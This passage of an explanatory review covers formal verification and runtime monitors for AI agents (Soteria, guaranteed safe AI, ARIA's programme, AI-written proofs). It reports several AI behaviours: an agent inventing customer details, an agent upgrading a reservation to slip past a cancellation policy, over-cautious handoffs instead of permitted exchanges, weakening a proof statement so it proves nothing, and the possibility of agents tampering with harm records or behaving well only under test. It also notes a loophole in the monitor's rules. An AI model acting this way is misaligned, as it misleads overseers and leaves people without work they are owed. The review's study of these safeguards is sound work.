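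Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks involved invented information. In one run, a customer didn't want to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the tool accepted this, and the benchmark counted the task as a success. The model invented information like this in 93.7% of its shop runs.

The study provides little evidence about how well formal checks work, because its verifier was a prompted language model with no guarantee of soundness. The system also accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this happened in only 28 runs, and treating those runs as failures hardly changed the results. Invented identifiers are a good target for a formal rule, because a program can test whether a value appeared in an earlier result. Sah and colleagues recommend such a test.

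The token count doesn't apply to formal checks of single calls either. It includes the planner's tokens as well as the verifier's, and a formal check needs no language model, though each retry does.

Agents could struggle to recover from a block by any check, formal or not, since they still have to find another way to finish the task. But Agent-C's results on the same benchmark suggest that stronger models can often find one. Dantas and colleagues give the verifier tax a prominent place in their review, but note that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

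### Soteria: proving the plan before the first call

Soteria, designed by He and colleagues, is meant to help agents recover when a tool call is blocked. The agent first writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that the plan follows the rules before any tool runs. A monitor then checks every call, and if it blocks one, the agent can use the plan to decide what to do next.

Their main example is the request "Cancel reservation RES123". One of the airline's rules is that the agent must confirm that none of the flights has been flown before it cancels a reservation. As a formula, this becomes

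∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*c*′ : NoFlown. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.id = *c*.id ∧ *c*′.result = true

In words, for every call *c* that cancels a reservation, there is an earlier call *c*′ to the "no flights flown" tool with the same reservation number and the result "true". Because the formula compares the reservation numbers, checking one reservation doesn't give permission to cancel another.

Soteria's rules can also trace where data comes from. One rule requires a refund amount to be derived from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent can't make up a number.

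The model writes its plan as a transition system, a chart of steps connected by conditions. In the example, its first attempt is:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, go to step 4. Otherwise, end without cancelling.
4. Cancel the reservation and end.

Soteria translates the plan into Dafny, a language with an automatic program verifier, and tries to prove three things. The first is that every call satisfies its tool's precondition. The tools haven't run yet, so the verifier assumes only what their postconditions guarantee about the results.

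The second is that the plan can't get stuck. Step 3 passes because every number is either at most 24 or more than 24. If the model had written "less than 24" and "more than 24", a booking exactly 24 hours old would have matched neither condition.

The third is that every path through the plan obeys the rules. The verifier keeps a list of calls for each tool along each path. On the path that ends in a cancellation, the list for the cancellation tool has one entry and the list for the "no flights flown" tool is empty, so the plan breaks the rule. Dafny rejects the plan, and Soteria reports the broken rule to the model. The model can add the missing check and try again, up to eight times.

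Long plans are harder to get right, so Soteria keeps a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures such as cancellations and refunds. With the library, GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without it. If no plan passes completely, the agent continues with the best partly verified one.

### Monitoring every call

The model might not follow a verified plan, so Soteria's monitor also checks each call before it runs. The monitor adds the call to the record with the result left blank, then evaluates the rules. If the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it, the monitor blocks the cancellation because the record has no earlier call checking that none of the reservation's flights have been flown. It also tells the agent which call is missing. Once the agent makes that call and gets the result "true", it can retry the cancellation,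 and the monitor allows it.

The monitor only searches a list of calls, so it needs neither a solver nor a language model. After a tool runs, the monitor also checks the result against the postcondition. If the result doesn't match, the contract was wrong and the proof can't be trusted, so Soteria stops the task.

In its normal mode, Soteria shows the agent the remaining steps of the plan but lets it do anything the monitor accepts. If the customer also asks about another reservation, the agent can look it up even though that step isn't in the plan. A stricter mode for high-stakes work allows only the steps in the plan.

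Checking the whole plan can also enforce obligations, which checking single calls can't. For example, one rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. The plan verifier can reject any plan that omits this read, whereas the monitor can only report the omission at the end.

### Soteria's results

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 for an airline, 114 for a shop, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and commands. Using four models, they compared Soteria with no guardrail and with three other kinds of guardrail, including AgentSpec. With Soteria, none of the models broke a rule on any task. No other method kept more than 93% of tasks free of violations.

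The table shows the safe success rate for Soteria and for whichever other method did best.

| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Shop, best other | Shop, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
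| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Opus 4.6 improved the most on the shop tasks, mainly because it had been too cautious without a guardrail, making the required kind of change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In one case it identified the customer, the order and the product over 11 calls, then transferred the customer to a human instead of exchanging the item. With Soteria, the plan specified which change to make.

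Soteria raised the average cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80, because it writes a new plan after each message from the customer. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and Soteria reduced their cost from $0.97 to $0.43 by preventing wasted steps.

To find out which part of the system did what, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: safe success | GPT-5.4-mini: conformance | Gemini 3 Flash: safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: conformance |
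|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| + proof of the plan | 46% | 80% | 32% | 56% |
| + sub-plans | 50% | 80% | 38% | 58% |
| + monitor | 60% | 100% | 62% | 100% |

The proof reduced violations only slightly, because the agents didn't always follow their plans. The monitor brought conformance to 100% and gave the largest increase in safe success. The experiment didn't test a monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the proof adds to a monitor.

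Soteria's advantage in completing tasks is also less certain than the main table suggests, because each figure there comes from a single attempt per task. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning retries instead of eight, the safe success rate averaged 50.8% for Soteria and 48.0% for AgentSpec, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in conformance was clearer, with 100% for Soteria and 91.2% for AgentSpec.

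### Who decides what counts as a violation

The absence of violations means that the agents obeyed 98 formulas. He and colleagues wrote these with a language model's help, checked them by hand, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results. Since the monitor blocks calls that break these formulas, full conformance shows that the monitor works as designed but isn't independent evidence that the formulas capture everything the airline or the shop would want.

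In one example from He and colleagues, an airline allows customers to cancel a business-class reservation at any time before the flights. An agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class in order to cancel it, a workaround that He and colleagues say the policy doesn't permit. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had also skipped the "no flights flown" check. But the two printed cancellation rules test the cabin class only as it was when the agent looked up the reservation. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and confirmed that no flights had been flown would satisfy both rules.

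On Toolathlon, the hardest of the three benchmarks, two models finished fewer tasks with Soteria than without any guardrail. Haiku 4.5 finished 4 of the 43 tasks instead of 7, and Opus 4.6 finished 8 instead of 13. Soteria still had the higher safe success rate, because without the guardrail only 2 of Haiku's 7 finished tasks and 5 of Opus's 13 were free of violations. Whether avoiding violations is worth finishing fewer tasks depends on which rules the agents broke. Some of the Toolathlon rules forbid dangerous actions, such as deletions in a live system. Others require precautions, such as listing a folder before writing to it, and an agent can break those without doing harm.

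## Proposals to verify the actions of general-purpose AI

Soteria's 98 formulas cover an airline, a shop and some office work, where people can list the tools and write rules for them. A general-purpose AI might give medical advice and then order laboratory supplies, and nobody has a list of rules for everything it could do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) nevertheless argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that the developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee.

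### Guaranteed safe AI

Their framework has three parts, which closely match those of the narrower systems described so far:

- The world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. It does the job of the safety model.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, like a safety requirement. It can also limit the probability of harm, or compare an outcome with what would have happened otherwise.
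- The verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. When it examines one output at a time, it is an action check.

The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that bears on the specification. The AI itself can remain a black box.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't provide such a guarantee. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Also, an AI that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests.

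The framework grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | a learned black-box simulator | the intuitions of human judges | improvised tests |
| 2 | learned causal models, with tests against human-made ones | ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | a standard set of tests |
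| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten rules for limited properties | tests with randomised details |
| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physics | logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | an automated search for failures |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts that people have audited | a search that also uses the AI's internal states |
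| 6 | | handwritten rules for comprehensive properties | a search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | everything people might want, in every context | the same, starting where failures seem likely |
| 8 | | | a search with known coverage after a limited time |
| 9 | | | a sound bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | the same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

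The numbers aren't comparable across columns. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only verifiers at Level 8 or above strong enough for a high-assurance guarantee.

The train's braking check has a handwritten requirement (Level 3) and a sound proof (Level 9). Experts can audit its equations of motion, but nobody derived them from fundamental physics, so its model also seems to be Level 3. Anthropic's classifier for coding agents interprets rules written in ordinary language, so its specification is Level 2, and its error rates come from tests.

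### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

A system that acts in the wider world will rarely have a model that experts have fully audited. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether a check can still limit the probability of harm when nobody knows which model is right.

One proposal predicts the harm an action could cause using several theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the predictions could hide a danger that only the correct theory predicts. The highest prediction is always a safe upper limit on the harm, but relying on it would let the most far-fetched theory block every action. The method therefore weights each theory by its probability given the data.

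For a proposed action *x* and data *D*, the check finds the theory τ that maximises

P(τ | *D*) × P(harm | *x*, τ)

This cautious theory's prediction of harm serves as the bound. Suppose a medical AI proposes a drug, and three theories describe how the drug interacts with the patient's other medicine.

| Theory | Chance of harm | Probability with little data | Product | Probability with more data | Product |
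|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 0.1% | 90% | 0.0009 | 99% | 0.00099 |
| Mild interaction | 5% | 9% | 0.0045 | 0.99% | 0.0005 |
| Dangerous interaction | 60% | 1% | 0.006 | 0.01% | 0.00006 |

With little data, the third theory has the largest product, so the bound is 60% and the check rejects the drug, even though the average prediction is only about 1.1%. With more data, the first theory has the largest product and the bound falls to 0.1%.

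By definition, the product of probability and predicted harm is at least as large for the cautious theory as for the true theory. Once the true theory is the most probable, the cautious theory can't have a higher probability, so it must predict at least as much harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with independent observations from a fixed source, the true theory almost surely becomes the most probable and stays so. The true theory must belong to a countable list of distinct theories and start with a probability above zero.

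However, the theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. If the early data is misleading, the check could estimate the interaction's risk at 0.1% when the true risk is 60%.

An agent's observations also usually depend on one another, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues give bounds for this case that hold only with a chosen probability. The bounds rely on the fact that the true theory's probability has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its starting value. A check can therefore use the highest prediction of harm among all theories above that level.

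If the true theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, the level is 0.5%. With the larger data set in the table, the first two theories qualify, so the bound is 5%. But if the AI started with a million equally likely theories, the level would be 1 in 20 million, and even a very improbable theory could block an action. This is a serious problem for open-ended tasks, which need many theories.

The method requires data that carry information about harm, although nobody has to write a formula for harm. Bengio and colleagues leave producing such data to future work. They also point out that an agent might tamper with the record so that harm doesn't appear in it. Like the Snake shield, the method limits the risk of each action but not of a whole run.

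### Can anyone define harm?

Critics of the wider programme have three main objections. Two tasks that Dalrymple and colleagues discuss help show how widely each objection applies. The narrow task is to build a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, and the open-ended one is to build a medical AI that diagnoses patients and recommends treatment.

The first objection is that harm to people is hard to define formally. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Designers can check something measurable instead, but an agent that searches for actions that pass the check will also find some that harm people. For example, if the medical AI only had to keep patients' reported pain low, it could prescribe too many painkillers.

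Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of this but reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers another approach, but it doesn't provide such a statement. More usefully, they suggest looking for conditions that are stricter than necessary but easier to state.

The objection has little force against the synthesiser. Its requirement can be a list of forbidden sequences, and a program can compare each order with the list. Experts may leave something off the list, but they don't need a theory of harm to write it. For the medical AI, the framework's example specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment, which no verifier could evaluate as written. A more specific condition, such as a maximum dose for each drug, would be easy to check and would prevent some serious mistakes, but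 it wouldn't detect a wrong diagnosis.

### Can a model be both accurate and checkable?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which are very hard to get. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, comparing asking for proofs in biology to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

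The narrow version of the synthesiser avoids most of this difficulty because its model only has to describe which sequence the machine produces for each order. If the requirement changes from "make nothing on this list" to "make nothing that could cause a disease", the model also has to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does in a living body. The medical AI needs such predictions from the start. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even a perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on the state of human cells.

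They give three replies:

- A model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker where knowledge is poor.
- An AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
- Every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

The first reply is sound, but it may leave the medical AI with a guarantee too weak to permit any treatment. The second is less convincing because an AI needs to predict only one course of events that works to carry out a plan, while a verifier has to cover every course of events that could cause harm. The AI's knowledge might also be spread through a neural network in a form that nobody can audit. The third reply correctly defends explicit models in general, but it doesn't show that an adequate one exists for a particular task.

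A supporter of provable safety who has written with Ben Goldhaber, one of the framework's co-authors, responded to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreeing with most of its specific comments but not its conclusions. The supporter expects both more powerful adversaries and much more mathematically capable AI, so past experience with formal methods may be a poor guide. This is a good reason to expect progress on proofs, but a weaker reason to expect complete data about a patient's cells.

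### Errors that the proof inherits

The third objection is that a proof about physical or social effects inherits every error in its model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a probability of at least

(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

that the requirement will hold in the real world. With ε = 0.01%, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but less than 0.01% for 100,000. The calculation is pessimistic, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. But it shows why a model that is good enough for a short task may support almost no guarantee for an AI that works continuously.

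Even the synthesiser is exposed to physical errors. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover. As one remedy, Dalrymple and colleagues discuss building the machine from simple components, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering. That is a large engineering project, but its scope is limited.

For the medical AI, the model also has to include people. Under the framework, it would allow for a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do. If the set includes a patient who takes ten times the prescribed dose, hardly any prescription will pass. If it includes only patients who follow instructions, the guarantee no longer holds when someone doesn't. Designers of self-driving cars face the same choice about other drivers, but they can reasonably use traffic law to decide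 which behaviours to include. Many social effects have no comparable set of rules.

The objections therefore do little to weaken the narrow proposals. They are strong against the open-ended ones, where the replies mostly show that other approaches have the same difficulties.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. The programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its funding as £59 million. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI and show that it worked in safety-critical settings. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as examples.

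ARIA has since changed course twice. It cancelled a competition to train specialised AI for the programme because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), frontier models had improved faster than he expected and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and verification.

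ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general chat service, assuming that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but this assumption proved false. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. Hatfield-Dodds had raised a related concern in his talk, that AI restricted to producing verified tools would be unable to compete with generally capable AI.

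The first-round projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled the processes mathematically, and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test systems. This preparation is useful but doesn't yet show that a gatekeeper can safely run a supply chain. Because ARIA changed direction before testing its original plan at full scale, the programme so far provides little evidence for or against the technical objections. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

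### AI that writes proofs

ARIA's focus on tools looks reasonable, because AI has become very good at writing formal proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

As with KeYmaera X, people have to trust only the small program that checks such a proof, not its author. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can write nonsense without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

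In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). They started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each test, Claude tried to prove that the program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes.

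EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

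These results are strong evidence that proofs about software have become much easier to produce. They also come from a favourable case, because the fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure and a processor's instructions have an exact meaning. The proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and hardware that works as specified. They don't rule out a program that returns a wrong answer without crashing.

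Other groups have proved more ambitious properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) verified the main security guarantees of the software behind the messaging service Signal. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. People have to judge whether those 26,000 lines are right, because the checker can verify only the proof.

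### What cheaper proofs change

Most of the checks described so far have to find their own evidence that an action is safe, often within milliseconds. If proofs became easier to produce, the agent could instead submit one with each proposed action, and the check would only have to validate it, which is usually much easier than finding a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code, so people wouldn't have to understand the agent or its proof.

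Having an agent write a proof for each action before taking it would suit slow decisions, such as whether to install new software on a power grid. A drone can't wait for a long proof at each step, but AI could prove the drone's braking formula in advance and verify the software that runs the check.

The agent must not be able to choose what it proves. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement. In their example, a model had to formalise the false claim that if 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, then 3<sup>*x*+2</sup> = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3<sup>*x*</sup> = 5, so the statement became true because it applied to nothing. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports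 that in OpenAI's October 2026 release of mathematical papers, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed.

People need to approve the requirement and the model before the agent starts work. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept only proofs of an approved specification. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar division of labour, in which agents write the proofs and people focus on reviewing the formal standards and main properties.

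Sometimes a single review can cover many tasks. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* proposes writing one program that generates the specification for every task of a certain kind, such as translating code between programming languages. This works for translation because the original program defines what the new one should do.

AI could immediately be used to prove that the synthesiser's control software compares every order with the list. Experts would still have to maintain the list, and engineers would still have to secure the hardware. AI could also prove that the medical system's software never exceeds a dose limit, but proving that the system's advice won't harm a patient would still require an acceptable definition of harm and an adequate model of that patient's body.
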